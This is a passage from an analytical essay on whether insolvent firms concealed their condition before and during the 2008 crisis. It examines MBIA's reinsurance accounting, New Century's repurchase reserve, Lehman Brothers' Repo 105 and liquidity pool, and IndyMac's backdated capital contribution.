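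In September 2004 the reinsurer with the secret agreement sued MBIA to enforce it. MBIA's directors investigated, and the company corrected its accounts for $70 million of the reinsurance in March 2005 and for the other $100 million that November. In January 2007 it agreed to pay $75 million to settle with state and federal regulators, without admitting wrongdoing (Business Insurance, *MBIA agrees to $75 million finite settlement*, 2007). MBIA's accounts had therefore concealed a loss for about seven years. But $170 million was only 3% of MBIA's equity when Ackman wrote. The first correction reduced six years of profits by $57 million in total, while MBIA's insurance business earned $804 million in 2004 alone.

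Investors reacted more strongly than the agencies. The price of five-year credit default swaps on MBIA rose from about 0.4% a year before the accounting news to as much as 1% after it, according to *Spitzer probe threatens MBIA bond guarantees*. In April 2005 it settled a little above 0.8%, roughly the price for a company rated BBB. If creditors expected to recover 40% of their money in a default, that price implied a chance of default of about 1.4% a year. Swap traders evidently doubted the AAA rating three years before MBIA lost it, but very few can have thought the company insolvent.

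Ackman's bet was expensive in the meantime. He had sold MBIA shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The shares traded at about $46 when the report came out, fell to $35 in 2003 and rose to $60 by the end of that year, when anyone who had gone short at $46 was losing 30%. Default swaps cost much less to hold. At 0.4% a year, five years of protection on $100 million of debt cost $2 million. Ackman started a new fund, Pershing Square, and bet against MBIA again with both shares and swaps. According to Institutional Investor's *Pershing Square Capital Management* (2015), the position drove away some of his investors before it earned the rest $1 billion. He sold the swaps at a large profit when MBIA's shares and bonds slumped in 2008. MBIA had not gone bankrupt, but he could profit without a default because other investors had come to fear one.

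### The losses came from later business

In the 33 years before October 2007, MBIA lost only $916 million. In the last quarter of 2007 it added $814 million to its loss reserves and recorded a $3.4 billion loss on the market value of its credit default swaps. MBIA (2008) explained in testimony to Congress that most of the new reserves were for home equity credit lines it had insured in 2006 and 2007, which were second mortgages to borrowers with strong credit scores. MBIA had become wary of subprime lending as early as 2004, when it stopped insuring weaker lenders, but it missed the same decline in standards at the lenders it trusted. Parkinson told Congress that the CDOs that hurt bond insurers most contained subprime bonds from late 2005 to 2007.

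MBIA had sold none of these guarantees when Ackman published his report. In 2002 he was right about the AHERF accounting and about how little equity stood behind MBIA's guarantees. He was also right that its record of almost no losses was a poor reason for confidence, since MBIA had gone to great lengths to protect that record. His early bet on the CDOs themselves did not pay off, as even the sympathetic commentator at Market Oracle concedes.

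Ackman's defenders can fairly answer that he was warning about a way of doing business. A company with guarantees worth 139 times its equity, under pressure to grow, was likely to insure something disastrous sooner or later. *Statement of William A. Ackman* (2008) makes this argument, blaming executives whose pay depended on the share price and who took more risk as competitors arrived. On that reading, the 2002 report was a good forecast of fragility. But fragility may never lead to serious losses, and MBIA might have come through 2008 with modest ones if it had treated home equity loans and CDOs as cautiously as it treated subprime lenders.

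### Insolvent, or only undeserving of AAA

By MBIA's own description, an insurer deserves a AAA rating if it could meet all its obligations even in extremely unlikely and stressful circumstances. A company can fall well short of that standard and still have far more assets than debts, as MBIA probably did from 2002 to 2006. Its concealed loss was small, the bonds it had insured were mostly paying, and the price of protection against its default was low. No one has produced a valuation from those years that shows its debts exceeding its assets.

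Early 2008 is harder to judge. According to *MBIA and Ambac Watch* (Calculated Risk, 2008), Ackman told regulators in January that MBIA and Ambac, another large bond insurer, would each lose around $12 billion, although each had reported market-value losses of less than $1.5 billion. MBIA objected that his model took its loss assumptions from an unnamed bank and ignored the actual deal terms. It said it had $17 billion in resources for paying claims. It also expected all but $200 million of the fall in the value of its swaps to reverse, because nobody could force it to settle at the market price and it would have to pay only if the bonds defaulted.

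That last point is sound about the cash MBIA would eventually pay, but it does not settle whether MBIA was insolvent at fair value. By MBIA's own figures, its swaps lost $3.7 billion in the second half of 2007, about what a buyer would have charged to take them over. Whether the rest of its guarantees had lost enough to make it insolvent depended on forecasts of mortgage defaults, which varied enormously. MBIA cannot have become insolvent much before October 2007, though, because its mortgage CDOs performed as it expected until the end of September.

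The rating agencies took less than nine months from then to downgrade MBIA. They affirmed its AAA rating with a warning in December 2007 and put it under review in January. In February, after MBIA had raised $2.65 billion of new capital, Moody's and S&P affirmed the rating again. Fitch cut it to AA in April, S&P did the same in early June, and Moody's lowered it five steps to A2 on 19 June. If MBIA was insolvent for part of this period, its AAA rating hid the insolvency for months, and the years since the 2002 challenge don't show how long an insolvency can stay hidden.

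Many people had reason to prolong those months. Dinallo believed that preserving some insurers' AAA ratings would best protect all their policyholders, so he helped them find capital. Analysts estimated that banks that had bought guarantees on their CDOs would have to write down $35 billion to $70 billion if the insurers lost their ratings. Ackman called the banks' plans to support the insurers an "artificial loss-deferral exercise". He also pointed out that the parent company had taken $1 billion out of the insurer in 2007, mostly to buy back shares at four to five times their price in February 2008. However, by February the AAA rating was misleading very few of the people who traded with MBIA, because many banks had already written down the guarantees and protection against default by several bond insurers cost more than 10% a year.

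### Claims that fall due over decades

A bond insurer's creditors cannot easily start a run. If a 30-year bond defaults in its fifth year, MBIA takes over the scheduled payments for the other 25 years instead of repaying the whole debt at once. On a $100 million bond paying 5%, with nothing recovered from the borrower, MBIA would owe $5 million a year and the $100 million only at the end. Its policies and swaps also did not require it to hand over collateral (cash or securities that protect the other side) when its rating fell. By February 2008 it had paid out only $44 million of the losses it had recorded for the last quarter of 2007.

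This is why MBIA survived a downgrade that would have brought down many lenders. Customers stopped buying new policies, but those who already had policies had no loan to call in. Its other creditors had a little more leverage, because MBIA also invested money for municipalities and had some obligations to post collateral, but not enough to bring it down. According to the blog Market Prognosticator's *Ackman and MBIA Inc* (2008), Ackman had predicted that the parent company would be insolvent by the second quarter of 2008. MBIA was downgraded that quarter but went on paying its debts.

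In 2009 MBIA moved its American municipal policies into a separate insurer, National Public Finance Guarantee, and left the mortgage guarantees in MBIA Insurance Corporation. By March 2010 Moody's rated the latter B3, deep in junk. That July *The Confidence Game* (2010), a post on the investor's blog Bronte Capital, said that MBIA "somehow soldiers on". MBIA still operates, though its staff fell from more than 480 at the end of 2007 to 75 in 2022, and its old policies are gradually expiring. In the first quarter of 2026 National insured about $21.5 billion of bonds, 23 times its capital, according to MarketBeat (2026).

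MBIA has had more debts than assets on its books for years. Its equity was −$876 million in 2022 and −$44.27 a share at the end of 2025, according to Yahoo Finance's *MBIA Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. MBIA Insurance Corporation accounted for −$53.35 of that, so the rest of the group was worth about $9 a share on paper. Policyholders' claims are against the subsidiary that insured them, which helps explain how the parent can keep operating. The recent trouble has come mostly from the supposedly safer municipal side. MBIA (2026) reported losses of $447 million in 2024 and $177 million in 2025, and its largest unresolved problem is $425 million of bonds from Puerto Rico's bankrupt electricity authority.

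MBIA's *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), filed in August, still lists the possibility that MBIA Insurance Corporation will be unable to pay claims on time. MBIA has kept operating with negative equity in its published accounts and a junk rating on this weak subsidiary, both visible to investors. Book figures are not fair values, but this is the best evidence in MBIA's history that a company can survive for years with debts larger than its assets.

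## New Century and Lehman Brothers, which depended on short-term lenders

MBIA survived a junk rating because the investors it had insured could not demand their money early. New Century Financial, a Californian mortgage lender, and Lehman Brothers had no such protection. Both borrowed heavily for periods of a day to a few months, and could stay in business only while lenders kept renewing the loans. Both also published misleading accounts, so they are likely examples if insolvent firms could hide for years before 2008.

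### New Century's missing reserve

New Century was one of the largest subprime lenders in the United States. It funded its mortgages with short-term credit from banks until it could sell them. The buyers could make it buy back a loan if the borrower missed the first payments or the paperwork turned out to be false. A returned loan was worth less than New Century had to pay for it, so the company kept a reserve to cover the expected losses.

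Michael Missal, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the company, reported in 2008 that this reserve was far too small. New Century had assumed that buyers would return bad loans within 90 days of the sale. Many took longer, and the company left a growing backlog of claims out of its calculation. For example, a lender that sells $1 billion of loans a month, takes back 2% of them and loses a fifth of the value of each will eventually lose $4 million on each month's sales. If claims take six months to arrive, it needs a reserve of $24 million, but counting only the last three months of sales would give it $12 million. New Century's error grew as defaults rose in 2006, and Missal found that the company reported a profit for the third quarter when it should have reported a loss.

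On 7 February 2007 New Century announced that it would correct its accounts for the first three quarters of 2006. By 12 March all its short-term lenders had stopped financing it or had said that they would. New Century said they could demand about $8.4 billion, which it did not have. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 April, 54 days after the announcement.

Missal's findings about the reserve do not show when New Century became insolvent, because a company can overstate its profit while its assets still exceed its debts. The largest errors came in the second and third quarters of 2006. Even if the company was already insolvent by mid-2006, it lasted about nine more months, and its accounts hid the problem for about seven of them.

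### Lehman's bet on commercial property

On 31 May 2008 Lehman reported assets of $639 billion, debts of $613 billion and equity of $26 billion. A fall of just over 4% in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent. Early that year, more than $200 billion of its funding came from repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back for slightly more, often the next day.

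Lehman's most dangerous holdings were in commercial property, and it bought many of them late in the boom. According to *Slow and steady saves the value* (2010), an article in the property investment magazine PERE, Lehman raised the limit on its property group's balance sheet from $36.5 billion in early 2007 to $60.5 billion a year later. The group regularly exceeded both limits.

Lehman had promised its regulator, the SEC, that it would not exceed its overall risk limit "under any circumstances". In May 2007 it committed to buying into Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, although the purchase would clearly break the limit, and then raised the limit. Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that Lehman had also decided in late 2006 to ignore its cap on the size of single transactions, and by July 2007 had committed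 to about 30 deals above the cap.

Lehman's stress tests left out commercial property, and the results it sent to the SEC never showed a loss as high as $4 billion. When staff added the missing assets to experimental tests in 2008, two scenarios produced losses of $9.4 billion and $13.4 billion. Valukas did not think creditors could sue the managers over the property purchases, because the managers had wrongly but sincerely expected them to be profitable. Lehman was still adding property in 2007, so it cannot have been carrying years of old losses on it in 2008.

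### Repo 105

From 2001 Lehman used what it called Repo 105, a variation on the ordinary repo. In an ordinary repo it handed over about $102 of securities for every $100 of cash. Accountants treat that as a loan, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet and the $100 appears as a debt. In a Repo 105 deal, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds, or $108 of shares, for every $100 of cash and recorded the deal as a sale.

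Lehman justified this with an American accounting standard, SFAS 140. Under the standard, a firm that promises to buy its securities back still controls them if it has received enough cash to cover substantially all of the cost of replacing them. The standard gave collateral worth between 98% and 102% of the cash as a typical case. Lehman reasoned that $100 was not enough to replace $105 of bonds, so it had given up control and could book a sale. It could not find an American law firm to confirm that these were true sales, so it ran the deals through its London subsidiary, relying on an English-law opinion from the firm Linklaters.

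A sale alone would not have made the firm look safer, because it only replaced bonds with cash, so Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. Suppose a bank has $1,000 of assets, $950 of debts and $50 of equity, so its assets are 20 times its equity. It exchanges $105 of bonds for $100 in cash and a $5 claim arising from its right to buy the bonds back, and its assets still total $1,000. It then uses the $100 to repay debts, which leaves $900 of assets and $850 of debts and lowers the ratio to 18. After the quarter ends, it borrows $100 again and buys back the bonds, and the ratio returns to 20.

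Lehman reported net leverage, which leaves out goodwill and some low-risk assets, such as loans to clients backed by securities. On 31 May 2008 it had net assets of about $328 billion and tangible equity of about $27.2 billion, a ratio of 12.1. Adding back the $50.4 billion of securities it had temporarily removed raises net assets to about $378 billion and the ratio to 13.9. Valukas made the same comparison for three fiscal quarters.

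| End of quarter | Securities removed ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditors normally regarded any item that changed net leverage by 0.1 as material. Repo 105 lowered the reported figure by 1.7 to 1.9. Lehman's actual leverage fell in the spring of 2008 by about as much as its reported leverage, but it stayed well above the reported level.

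Until early 2007 Lehman generally removed $20 billion to $25 billion this way. Investors then began pressing investment banks to cut their borrowing, and the amount rose because many of Lehman's assets had become hard to sell without a large loss. A Repo 105 deal cost more than an ordinary repo, but staff who had to meet quarterly targets did not mind. In February 2008 one manager asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or outright sales and wrote that the cost was "irrelevant". In April Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president two months later, called the practice "another drug we r on". Lehman's directors, the rating agencies and government regulators all told Valukas that they had not known about it and would have wanted to know.

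Repo 105 is probably the best-known deception of the crisis, but it did not hide a loss. In the example above, the bank's equity stays at $50 throughout the transaction. Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010), a financial blog post, describes the $50 billion as hidden liabilities and as only one of the firm's cover-up mechanisms, but Lehman had also removed the bonds that backed those liabilities. More than nine tenths of the bonds were Treasury securities or bonds from federal agencies, according to Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, an economist's study of why the central bank did not rescue the firm. He concluded that restoring both the bonds and the liabilities would not significantly change the estimate of Lehman's solvency. Lehman misreported its leverage, and MBIA concealed a loss, for about seven years each, but neither fact means the firm was insolvent for that long.

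### What the property was worth

Lehman's accounts could have hidden an insolvency if it had overvalued its assets. In May 2008, it reported $249 billion of the assets it held on its own account at fair value, divided into three levels by the evidence for their value. Level 1 assets have a price on an active market, and Level 2 assets have dealers' quotes or prices for something similar. For Level 3 assets, the owner has to estimate what a buyer would pay, often with its own model. Lehman had $41.3 billion in Level 3, mostly mortgage assets and stakes in private companies, and another $20.7 billion of real estate for sale, whose value also depended on judgement. Ball treats the total of $62 billion as the most Lehman could have overstated its assets, in the unlikely case that all of this was worthless.

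Lehman had a reason to avoid selling even a few properties cheaply, because investors would then ask why it valued the rest so highly. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Valukas that such sales would have revealed "a lot of air in [its] marks". An internal Lehman paper from early 2007 recommended doing more Repo 105 deals instead of selling subprime loans and commercial mortgage bonds before the end of the quarter, since the deals would improve the reported ratio without forcing Lehman to accept the losses.

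Outsiders doubted Lehman's accounts months before the bankruptcy. David Einhorn, a hedge fund manager who was betting against Lehman's shares, argued in speeches in April and May 2008 that it should have written down its property by billions more. From the start of June the shares traded below book value, the equity per share in the accounts. For most of July, August and September they traded at between 40% and 60% of book value, while shares in competing investment banks mostly traded above it. Anyone relying on the accounts could have been misled, but investors could see from the share price that others did not believe the accounts.

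Valukas found less overvaluation than Einhorn's speeches suggested. His team did not find enough evidence to call Lehman's figures unreasonable for its mortgages, mortgage bonds, CDOs or derivatives. It did think the methods used to value a $7.8 billion portfolio of real estate projects were poor, but it did not estimate the error. It also thought the $4.2 billion stake in Archstone was overvalued by $140 million to $400 million. The team had not checked every asset. In *Lehman Examiner Punted on Valuation*, the law professor Partnoy (2010) found the volume on valuation even more troubling than the one on Repo 105.

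Several banks reached much larger figures when they inspected the assets in September. Barclays, which was considering a purchase, first estimated that Lehman had overvalued its assets by $7.5 billion, then raised the figure to between $23 billion and $27 billion on 13 September. Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse, which Geithner had asked to examine the books, reported that $58 billion of property was overvalued by $19 billion to $22 billion. Bank of America thought the likely losses would use up all of Lehman's $28.4 billion of reported equity. These banks had a better view of the assets than outsiders, but they were working in a hurry, were under instructions to help pay for a rescue or a purchase, and would all have benefited from a lower price.

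### The liquidity pool

On 9 June 2008 Lehman told investors that its liquidity pool, the cash and easily sold property it held to meet short-term debts, had reached a record $45 billion. Lehman already could not readily use some of this money. Banks such as Citigroup and JPMorgan cleared its trades, advancing it money during the day that it repaid in the evening, and they wanted security in case it failed before repaying. In June Lehman pledged $5 billion to JPMorgan and deposited $2 billion with Citigroup, money it could withdraw only by disrupting its own trading. It continued to count nearly all of this $7 billion in a pool of about $40 billion.

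In September JPMorgan took more than $9 billion on top of that. On 10 September Lehman announced that it still had about $41 billion it could quickly turn into cash. Valukas discovered an internal document from that week that gives a different figure.

| Date in September 2008 | Easily turned into cash ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 9.4 |
| 11 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 1.4 |

The day before the announcement, Lehman's pool contained $40.6 billion. About $15 billion was pledged to the clearing banks and $0.9 billion would have taken time to sell, leaving the $24.7 billion in the table. Then repo lenders refused to renew, hedge funds took their business elsewhere and the clearing banks asked for more security. By Friday 12 September, Lehman did not have enough cash to open on Monday.

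*Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did* names the collateral calls, particularly JPMorgan's, as the immediate cause of the bankruptcy. Ball gives more weight to the loss of repos. The two explanations are compatible, because Lehman arranged many of its repos through JPMorgan, which was therefore exposed to the same risk. According to *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, Lehman's directors did not learn that much of the liquidity pool was locked up until a meeting on the evening of 14 September. They voted for bankruptcy at that meeting.

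The pool hid Lehman's shortage of cash, so outsiders could not see how close the firm was to cash-flow insolvency. This began with the deposit at Citigroup in June and lasted about three months.

### What the supervisors knew

On 13 June 2008 Donald Kohn, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote to its chairman, Ben Bernanke, that the question was "when and how" Lehman would go out of business, "not whether". Lehman went bankrupt three months later. Officials at the Treasury, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had worried about the firm since at least 2007. After the near-collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed sent teams to work inside Lehman. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, repeatedly urged Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, to raise capital or find a buyer.

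Neither the SEC nor the New York Fed ordered Lehman to do anything. Valukas concluded that the SEC was Lehman's main regulator, because the firm had joined a voluntary programme that put the whole group under SEC supervision. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told him that the agency had authority only over Lehman's American brokerage. Geithner described the New York Fed as a "rather late, reluctant creditor" with no power over Lehman's behaviour. In October 2007 SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over its new risk limit, but asked only whether managers had reported this internally. In May and June 2008 Lehman failed several tests of its ability to survive a run, and neither agency told it to hold more cash.

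The SEC and New York Fed teams did not always share what they found. The SEC knew about the $2 billion at Citigroup in June but did not inform the New York Fed, which learned of it in late August. The New York Fed knew by July about the $5 billion at JPMorgan, and by 20 August that Lehman was counting it in the pool, but did not tell the SEC. Together, they could have worked out that at least $7 billion of the reported pool was unavailable. Michael Hsu, an SEC official, realised on 12 September that clearing banks had almost the whole pool, but the agency still did not require Lehman to correct its announcement.

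This was forbearance, and it helped Lehman keep misleading its shareholders and lenders. But Kohn's email is weaker evidence of hidden insolvency than it seems, because he predicted failure, and a run can make even a solvent firm fail. Forbearance can keep a bank with insured deposits open for years, but it could not do so for Lehman, which needed private lenders to renew more than $100 billion of repos. Valukas thought earlier action might have allowed a less disruptive failure, though he could not say that any particular regulatory order would have saved the firm.

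### Was Lehman insolvent?

Valukas's financial advisers did not try to value every asset. They added up what investors would pay for Lehman's shares and for its debts, since together these have a claim on everything the firm owns:

value of assets = market value of shares + market value of debts.

Under one test, Lehman was insolvent if the combined market value of its debts and shares was less than the face value of its debts. Suppose a firm owes $600 billion, its debts trade at an average of 98% of face value and its shares are worth $9 billion in total. Investors are valuing its assets at $588 billion plus $9 billion, or $597 billion, so it is insolvent by $3 billion.

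On this test Lehman was insolvent from 11 to 15 July 2008, on 28 July, on several days between 19 and 28 August, on 4 September, and on every day from 8 September. On all but one of the other days from 10 July, its assets exceeded its debts by less than 1%. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence for a court to find Lehman insolvent from 8 September. He then moved the date back to 2 September because the Korea Development Bank had decided by then not to invest in Lehman. Other investors did not learn this until 9 September, and a buyer who knew it would have paid less for the firm. Valukas thought that knowledge of Repo 105 and the depleted pool would also have lowered the price, but saw no reliable way to estimate by how much.

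Ball rejects this method because the prices of a firm's shares and debts depend partly on the chance that it will go bankrupt, and bankruptcy itself destroys value. For example, a firm with $600 billion of assets and $590 billion of debts is solvent by $10 billion. Suppose investors see a 40% chance of a bankruptcy that would reduce the assets to $500 billion. If the firm survives, creditors receive $590 billion and shareholders keep $10 billion. If it fails, creditors receive $500 billion and shareholders nothing. The debts are therefore worth $554 billion and the shares $6 billion. Their total of $560 billion is $30 billion less than the firm owes, so the test wrongly classifies it as insolvent.

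The objection is strong for the days after 8 September, when bankruptcy was close and investors expected a chaotic one. At the end, the test put Lehman's shortfall at about $35 billion, which may reflect the coming bankruptcy more than the value of the assets. The objection also applies to July and August, but less strongly, because the risk of bankruptcy was smaller. Apart from the effect of the information that Lehman concealed, the test is therefore more likely to date the insolvency too early than too late.

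Lehman reported about $28 billion of equity on 31 August. Ball estimated from the other banks' inspections that it had overvalued its assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which puts its equity between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion. With assets of $600 billion, that is too close to zero for anyone to be confident whether Lehman was solvent. Ball also thought that property prices in September 2008 were below what the assets would eventually pay, so Lehman was probably solvent if its assets could be held until they paid out. Its finance chief, Ian Lowitt, claimed on 10 September that its American home loans would still earn 12% a year if half of them defaulted and the lender recovered only 40% of each. Lowitt had a strong motive to be optimistic, but Ball knew of no one who had disputed the calculation.

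Bernanke wrote in his memoirs that Lehman was "deeply insolvent". William Cline and Joseph Gagnon took the same view in 2013, based on creditors' losses. In March 2014 the bankrupt parent company had $86 billion to pay $304 billion of accepted claims. According to Ball, Cline and Gagnon argued that the cost of the bankruptcy could not account for all of the creditors' losses.

But a shortfall of that size cannot have existed before the filing, unless Lehman had misstated assets that almost nobody has questioned. In May 2008 its equity was $26 billion, and $62 billion of its assets were hard to value. Even if all of those were worthless, Lehman would have been insolvent by only $36 billion. The rest of the gap must have other causes, some of which are known. Lehman had derivative contracts with a face value of $35 trillion, and the bankruptcy allowed the other parties to end them on terms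 that favoured themselves. Its restructuring advisers estimated the resulting loss at $50 billion to $75 billion. Bryan Marsal, who ran the estate, said that for 90 days his staff did not know whom Lehman owed or which assets it owned. Ball admits that nobody has traced the full $200 billion, so Cline and Gagnon may well be right that the firm was insolvent to some degree. But the estate's losses are a poor guide to how deeply.

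Barclays' offer for Lehman also suggests that Lehman had little equity. On 13 September Barclays provisionally agreed to pay $3 billion for nearly all of the firm, provided that other banks financed $40 billion of its worst assets. That price was far below the $28 billion of equity that Lehman had reported. But Barclays had been waiting for a "very, very distressed price" and knew that Lehman had no other bidder. The deal collapsed the next day because the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's debts at once, and British law required a shareholder vote first.

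Officials partly determined when Lehman failed. Ball estimates that a loan of about $88 billion would have kept the firm open for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending programme would have accepted as security. In his first testimony on the bankruptcy, on 23 September 2008, Bernanke said that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. From October he argued instead that the collateral was insufficient and a loan would have been illegal. Morgan Stanley, which faced a run in the weeks after Lehman failed, borrowed up to $107 billion from the Fed's programmes and survived. With the same help, Lehman might have lasted longer while barely solvent or slightly insolvent, but because of public support, not because its troubles had gone unnoticed.

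### How long Lehman was insolvent

The answer depends on which loss date one accepts.

| Reason for the loss date | Loss date | Time until bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Assets already overvalued by $30 billion in late 2007 | 30 November 2007 | 9½ months |
| Share and debt prices first fall below the test | 11 July 2008 | 66 days, with breaks |
| Valukas, allowing for the failed Korean talks | 2 September 2008 | 13 days |
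| Valukas, from market prices alone | 8 September 2008 | 7 days |
| Ball's upper estimate of equity | None before the bankruptcy | 0 days |

November 2007 is the date that best supports the claim that Lehman had long been insolvent. It assumes that the highest estimate of overvaluation in September 2008 was already true nine months earlier, when Lehman's reported equity was $22.5 billion. That is hard to believe because property values kept falling during those months, so Lehman's assets had probably been overvalued by less the previous autumn. On 1 February 2008 Lehman's shares still reached $66, valuing the company at about $35 billion. Investors did not know about Repo 105, but it concealed no losses. In June investors bought $6 billion of new Lehman shares, which they were unlikely to do if they thought the company was worthless.

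Lehman's books and ratings showed serious weakness before most of these loss dates. S&P lowered its rating on 2 June, and Lehman announced a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion on 9 June. If it became insolvent in July or September, it never looked healthy while insolvent. New Century fits the claim better, because its accounts looked sound while its reserve was too small, but that lasted only a few quarters. Its lenders withdrew within five weeks of its admitting the error.

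## What regulators allowed: IndyMac in 2008 and the largest US banks in 2009

IndyMac Bank, another Californian mortgage lender, had federal insurance on most of its deposits, a protection that New Century and Lehman Brothers lacked. It was a thrift, a savings bank that mainly makes home loans, and one agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), had clear authority over its capital. Lenient supervisors had let many insolvent thrifts stay open for years in the 1980s. IndyMac closed on 11 July 2008, about eleven months after the market for its loans collapsed.

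### IndyMac's unsaleable loans

IndyMac grew from nearly $5 billion of assets in 2000 to more than $30 billion in early 2008, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009). It made or bought mortgages and sold them on, handling more than $90 billion of loans in 2006. Many were Alt-A loans, and IndyMac often did not check the borrower's income. Some of its adjustable-rate loans let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest and add the rest to the debt. In 2006, three quarters of borrowers with these loans paid only the minimum.

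When buyers disappeared in the second half of 2007, IndyMac moved $10.7 billion of loans that it had planned to sell from "held for sale" to "held to maturity". Without bids, nobody knew what discount a buyer would have demanded, but a discount of 20% would have meant a loss of $2.1 billion. In March 2008 staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated that IndyMac needed between $2 billion and $3.5 billion of new investment to avoid failure. It may therefore have been insolvent at fair value by the end of 2007, and it very probably was by spring 2008. By May borrowers were at least 90 days late on 12.2% of its riskier mortgages.

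IndyMac replaced its lost funding with brokered deposits, which brokers gather from savers seeking the highest interest rate. These deposits rose from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008. Insurance made the savers indifferent to IndyMac's health, but they could still withdraw their money when their deposits matured. About $12 billion of certificates of deposit were due to mature within six months, and IndyMac had only $3.5 billion left in its credit lines.

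### A payment dated six weeks early

American regulators sort banks into five classes by capital. To be in the top class, "well capitalized", a bank must have total capital of at least 10% of its assets, with riskier assets given more weight. A bank in the next class down needs an FDIC waiver to accept brokered deposits. IndyMac depended on those deposits, so even a small shortfall below 10% mattered a great deal to it.

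In the spring of 2008 IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, reviewed its accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March and proposed corrections that would have taken its capital ratio below 10%. On a conference call on 9 May, the chief executive asked the auditor and the OTS's regional director whether IndyMac could count money that its parent company was paying in that day as if it had arrived by 31 March. The regional director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million, and IndyMac assigned $18 million of it to the earlier quarter, the amount it needed to keep the ratio from falling below 10%. These details come from the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009). Ernst & Young accepted the treatment solely because the OTS had approved it, and IndyMac could then file its quarterly report on time.

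Accounting rules would have allowed IndyMac to count the money in March only if its parent had signed a binding promise to pay before the quarter ended, which it had not done. International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating* quotes an OTS spokesman as saying that the fault came down to "a piece of paper in a file". The parent had about $18.3 million in cash on 31 March, so IndyMac could have met the rule if anyone had thought of it in time. This is a fair defence of the amount counted, but it does not excuse an official for letting a weak thrift report itself as stronger than it was.

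The OTS found five other thrifts that had backdated payments from their owners by 11 to 51 days. It made only one of the five reverse the entry. In one case, the agency's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating. By February 2009, the thrift he had ordered to backdate was in the lowest of the five capital classes.

John Reich, the OTS's director, later defended his agency in a letter to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner. ProPublica's *IndyMac exposes rift between regulators* quotes him asking whether reports of regulatory capital are "intended to inform the public" about a bank's health. He argued that these reports may mislead investors because many of the regulators' actions are secret. About 10,000 IndyMac depositors with balances above the insurance limit lost $270 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac's shuffle ran over depositors*.

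### How much time leniency bought

The $18 million was less than six cents for every $100 of IndyMac's assets, too little to hide an insolvency, but it gave the bank access to brokered deposits. The banking consultant Bert Ely told Marketplace's *IndyMac backdating helped downfall* (2008) that this kept IndyMac open for at least another couple of months. That fits the dates, since the OTS closed the bank nine weeks after the call.

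The OTS had been lenient for much longer than that. Examiners grade banks from 1, the best, to 5, and the OTS gave IndyMac a 2 in every full examination from 2001 to 2007. It sent as many as 40 examiners at a time, who noticed weak lending standards but relied on the managers' promises to improve. In January 2008 the OTS lowered the grade to 3. In April the examiner in charge worried that a public order would make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital, a typical reason for forbearance. The OTS took no enforcement action until June, and its list of problem thrifts for that month did not include IndyMac. It lowered the grade to 5 on 1 July.

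However, IndyMac was still solvent when regulators gave it good grades before 2007, and it could still sell its loans at a profit in 2006. The regulators had overlooked a dangerous way of doing business, as rating agencies had when they rated MBIA AAA. The earliest reasonable date for IndyMac's losses is August 2007, when it could no longer sell its loans at a profit, so it was insolvent for at most eleven months.

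Outsiders had good warning before IndyMac failed. In its report for the first quarter of 2008, IndyMac gave its capital ratio as 10.26% but disclosed that recent downgrades of its mortgage bonds would have cut it to 9.27%. The Treasury Office of Inspector General thought the OTS should have acted on that disclosure in May. The OTS blamed the collapse on a letter from Senator Charles Schumer, published in late June, which questioned IndyMac's health and led depositors to withdraw $1.55 billion. The letter probably determined the week IndyMac failed. But FDIC staff had identified the shortage of money three months earlier, and the head of an investment firm that had considered rescuing IndyMac said the letter had not influenced its decision to stay out.

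By the end of 2008 the FDIC expected IndyMac's failure to cost it $10.7 billion, about a third of the bank's assets. Some of that loss came from the fall in house prices after July, so IndyMac's debts may have exceeded its assets by less than that on the day it closed. But the loss is large enough to make IndyMac one of the clearest cases of insolvency in 2008.

### How banks carry loans and securities

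The largest US banks had much more room than IndyMac to delay admitting losses, because accounting rules treat the same fall in value differently depending on how a bank classifies the asset. The table below shows the rules at the start of 2009.

| Asset | Value in the books | When a fall in price reduced reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Loans the bank means to keep | Amount owed, less an allowance for losses | Only when the bank raised the allowance |
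| Loans held for sale | Cost or market value, whichever was lower | At once |
| Securities held for trading | Fair value | At once |
| Securities available for sale | Fair value | When the bank judged the fall more than temporary |
| Securities held to maturity | Cost, adjusted over time | When the bank judged the fall more than temporary |

By moving its unsold mortgages from the second row to the first, IndyMac stopped further falls in their market price from reducing its profit.

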